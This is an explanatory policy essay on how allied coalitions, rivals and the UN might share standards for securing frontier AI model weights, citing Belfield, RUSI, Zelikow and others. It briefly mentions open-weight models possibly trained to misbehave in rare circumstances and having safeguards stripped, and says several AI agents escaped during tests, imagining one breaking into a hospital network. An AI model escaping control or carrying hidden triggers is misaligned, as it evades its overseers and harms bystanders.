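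Secrecy justifies a small group for studying attackers, but not for writing most of the security standards. The SL5 draft's requirements come largely from documents that outsiders could obtain, and ETSI needed no secrets for its AI standard. Zelikow and colleagues also want published, voluntary guidance to come first and formal technical standards later, as the research matures.

One argument for keeping a partnership small is that trust needs few members, and each added member does raise the risk of a leak. If each member independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, five members would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and 18 members about 30%. But members aren't equally careful, and one country with a million cleared staff may be riskier than several with a thousand each. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentions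 Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who passed American atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Several of the other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding Britain would not have kept the secret.

Even if a small group is best, it needn't be the Five Eyes. Zelikow and colleagues warn against extending the coalition to all five as "an automatic reflex", because the partnership grew out of wartime cooperation on signals intelligence. They think the partnership's main contribution could be its experience of building trust and running joint security. A group chosen for AI today might well include the Netherlands or Japan before New Zealand.

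The joint guidance offers some support for the view that good standards written by a small group spread later. Agencies from four countries signed the December 2024 advice on Salt Typhoon, and agencies from 13 signed the much more detailed advisory eight months later, so a group can admit more partners even when the subject is sensitive. The British and American guidelines of 2023 also led to a European standard.

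However, agencies from 18 countries signed the first AI document, and no later one has had signatories from as many countries. The intelligence partnership grew from two members to five in ten years, then admitted no new members for the next seventy. Existing partners can also lose access. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Zelikow and colleagues add that the United States and Britain eventually repaired their nuclear relationship.

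Countries outside these partnerships can also follow the advice more easily than they can shape it. Estonia can adopt a finished standard in weeks, but by then it's too late to object that small countries can't afford the tests. Outsiders may also refuse a sound design if they had no part in it and distrust the designer, as delegates at ISO did when they rejected the NSA's ciphers.

### A partnership modelled on a fighter jet

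Belfield proposes a larger and more ambitious allied group, in which the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would pay for a shared data centre and train frontier models there. The likely members include Britain, some EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

The model is the F-35, a fighter jet that the United States developed with Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway. Countries joined in three tiers. Those in higher tiers contributed more money, had more access to the technology and got an earlier place in the queue for aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and excess costs.

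Cost is one reason to share with allies. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run might need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and five gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. Allies could contribute money, chips, engineers and cheap electricity.

They would get less control in return. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, who could withdraw if they objected. Even advance notice would be more than the allies are publicly known to have received in June.

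Belfield imagines allies seeking better terms by threatening to build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. The threat isn't very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence against China. It might still persuade Washington to include allies properly, since losing their cooperation would slow an American project.

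Belfield ranks an allied project as more secure than private companies but less secure than a purely American project. American security services would guard the main site, which would be in the United States. Members might also receive the model's weights to run in their own countries, under monitoring like that used for nuclear fuel. The partnership would therefore have to agree on a standard for securing weights before it could share much. That requirement is a better incentive than any joint guidance offers, because a country that failed the inspection would not get the model.

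Belfield considers an allied project less feasible than either a private or a purely national one. No government has agreed to one. For now, allies buy models from American companies, without a share in the decisions or a guaranteed supply.

### The case against

RUSI argues that treating access to models as a national security matter leads to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. The argument is directed mainly at American policy, but some of it applies to any closed group.

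Fragmentation means that each developer and government invents its own levels of access. A security researcher might qualify for one company's restricted model but not another's, without learning why. RUSI doesn't object to the levels themselves, since it is sensible to vet people before giving them a powerful hacking tool. It asks who sets the criteria, whether they are public, and how applicants can appeal, which they can't do effectively if the threshold is classified.

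The most obvious drawback is exclusion, which affects even members of the Five Eyes. RUSI observes that the June measures left out every country except the United States. It describes national programmes, including a British one in which a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". If Britain, a founding member of the alliance, wants to protect itself against decisions made in Washington, a promise of closer cooperation probably won't satisfy Chile, which is outside the alliance.

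RUSI uses "capture" to mean that a government can shape a company's products when the company has to negotiate alone. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. A published standard that applied to every developer would give it a rule to cite.

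Companies can't easily solve this with promises to their customers. In 2025 Microsoft told Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That promise is useful when an order comes with a few weeks' notice, but Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice.

RUSI proposes that governments and companies first agree on basic terms, such as what triggers a review and what a "trusted partner" has to do, and turn these into formal standards later. Zelikow and colleagues recommend much the same order, but they put the most sensitive work in a small coalition, while RUSI wants even national security access to follow a framework that other governments can see and adapt. The two proposals are compatible if the coalition keeps its attack methods secret but publishes its rules for admitting people.

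### National models and Chinese downloads

Many countries are now investing in their own models. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa, Sarvam in South Asia, and Falcon and ALLaM in the Middle East. The European Commission has announced a package on technological sovereignty that includes support for open-source AI and more computing infrastructure.

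The June order can't explain most of this. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February 2026, four months earlier, and governments also want models that work well in their own languages. But the order gave them another argument for spending the money, because the United States has now cut off a commercial model.

These programmes can reduce dependence but are unlikely to end it. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). That leaves about 10% for everyone else. A country with a small part of that can train a good model for its schools and courts, but will struggle to build one that matches the best American models at finding flaws in software.

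A quicker alternative is to download a Chinese model. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, although the country's cyber agency co-signed two of the joint AI documents. Speakers at a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less available or affordable, and that some combined the two.

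Open-weight models have one great security advantage for users, because no foreign government can switch them off. Users can also run them on their own machines and keep their data at home. But nobody can withdraw a model if it turns out to be dangerous, and anyone can remove its safeguards. The developer may also have trained it to behave badly in rare circumstances that a user's tests would miss. Rules for guarding weights don't help once the weights are public, but the advice for users still does, especially the advice to inspect imported models and limit what agents can access.

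An American-led club therefore makes it harder to spread its own standards when it cuts off outsiders. The more often it does so, the more of them will run models whose makers never agreed to those standards. Admitting them would not completely reverse this trend, because they could still run such models for free.

### Weak security outside the circle

Attackers can exploit poor security in countries that the club leaves out. They might steal a frontier model from a badly guarded data centre there, or use an insecure company to break into its customers in allied countries. Resellers can also set up wherever the authorities don't look closely and sell access to American models to the companies accused of distillation.

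Belfield discusses a more extreme case, a "compute haven" that attracts developers by having no rules. Under the proposed remedy, an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. In principle, governments could make protecting model weights a condition of certification, which would extend a standard well beyond the countries that wrote it.

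This would work only while chips remain scarce. RUSI warns that Chinese companies are catching up. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that they were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His estimate would leave time to use chips as an incentive, but if RUSI is right, a country that dislikes the conditions may soon be able to buy them elsewhere.

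The United States has already started a group of suppliers, though for a different purpose. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. After a summit in June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Chile and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. The declaration isn't binding, and several participants in the July discussion doubted that the initiative had much to offer without a public plan. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. If the United States promised them access in return for guarding any weights they hold, both sides would get something they want.

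### Could rivals share ways to protect weights?

During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't start a war. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this example to show that a country can benefit from a rival's better safeguards.

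They identify four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. Joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a back door. Of the four areas of work they compare, verification methods and shared protocols seem easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or model testing. Protocols mostly consist of what both sides already know, so working on them together reveals less.

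Standards for protecting weights are one of the protocols they consider. Each developer would keep its own defences confidential, but rivals could work together on three things:

- encryption methods designed for very large files of weights
- common connections for hardware security modules, which store keys
- ways for an outsider to check a developer's security without seeing the weights

Common interfaces look easiest to share. A specification for how a computer requests a key from a module doesn't reveal any key. Countries already cooperate through ISO on requirements for such modules while building their own. Encryption methods are also suitable, because cryptographers normally publish them so that others can look for mistakes.

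Outside checks are much harder because an inspector who visits a data centre to confirm that its security works will also see what kind of security it has. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Open Skies Treaty as a partial answer. It allowed countries to fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first.

Something similar might work for a bandwidth limit. Engineers from both countries could examine a simple meter that reports only whether outgoing traffic has stayed below an agreed figure, and then seal it onto the cable. The meter would never read the data. But it would have to cover every cable out of the building, and confirming that none had been missed would take a thorough inspection. A hidden fault in the meter could also let one side cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification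 tools in public and paying people to find flaws, which would make such cheating harder.

However, the nuclear comparison is imperfect because the United States didn't intend to steal Soviet warheads, whereas American and Chinese intelligence services both have reasons to want the other country's models. Each government would hinder its own spies by helping its rival secure its models.

The United States and China could reasonably cooperate on protection up to about SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, because neither country gains if a ransomware gang gets hold of a frontier model. Cooperation makes much less sense above SL3, where the standard is designed to stop attackers such as the two governments themselves. Sharing the text of a standard carries little risk in any case, because Chinese engineers can already read ETSI's standard and the SL5 draft.

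China's interest in such a standard may also grow, because companies that stop publishing their best models have to guard them. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, but participants in the July discussion saw a shift towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits on AI, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). On 26 September, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting planned for November. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety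 channel* (2026).

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it wasn't clear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel's most plausible use is to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped during a test, as several did over the summer, and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick message could explain the accident, identify the server involved and confirm that the developer had shut the agent down, without revealing anything about model weights.

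The channel would be less useful after a theft of model weights. American officials would hardly ask Beijing for help if they suspected China, and they might not want to admit the loss even if they suspected criminals.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent. Bessent also said American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two governments evidently think they can discuss accidents while competing over almost everything else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

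Washington has publicly agreed with its main rival on a channel for AI incidents, but it hasn't published a promise to warn its allies before it cuts off access to a model. That contrast is uncomfortable for allies, although they have many other ways to reach American officials, and an incident channel is different from a guarantee of access.

### China's case for a wider forum

China says that every country should take part in governing AI and that the UN should be the main channel. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this in September, the day after Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", as quoted in Global Times' *AI should not be owned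 by major countries* (2026).

China applies the same argument to security. In November, Britain's NCSC reportedly predicted that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Mao accused Britain of politicising cyber security and called for new international rules under the UN, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). China is outside the allied groups, so it has an interest in moving the discussion to the UN, where it has a seat. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but its hacking of other countries' power and telephone networks makes it a less credible advocate for common rules on hacking.

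China is also building its own group. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Speakers at the July discussion noted that the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. Some saw the project as more of a display than a set of commitments.

Countries that mainly use AI may have to choose between the US-led initiative and similar ones. The United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on AI opportunity in June. In August, a report said the US government planned to tell the signatories that they couldn't also belong to duplicate initiatives. China answered that it opposed "camp-based confrontation" and that countries had the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). If Washington enforced such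 a rule, countries outside its camp might not adopt a security standard it promoted, and attackers would then know to look for easier targets there.

### What the UN can offer

All 193 UN member states could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, researchers and civil society groups attended too. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes. The others were AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, and human rights and oversight.

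The more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand show why a universal security standard would be difficult. Governments put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The two goals overlap, since a country can't enforce security rules without trained inspectors. But a government with little money for AI may prefer to spend it on computers than on inspectors.

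The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The UN's scientific panel presented its first report, but its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence. Participants in the July discussion saw the dialogue as a real opportunity for poorer countries to influence the subject, although some found it abstract.

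Zelikow and colleagues are sceptical of universal controls. They point to the disappointing record of the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement. A forum of 193 states is also unsuitable for sharing secret warnings. It could still support countries that the other circles neglect, for example by helping them train staff to carry out the published advice. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.
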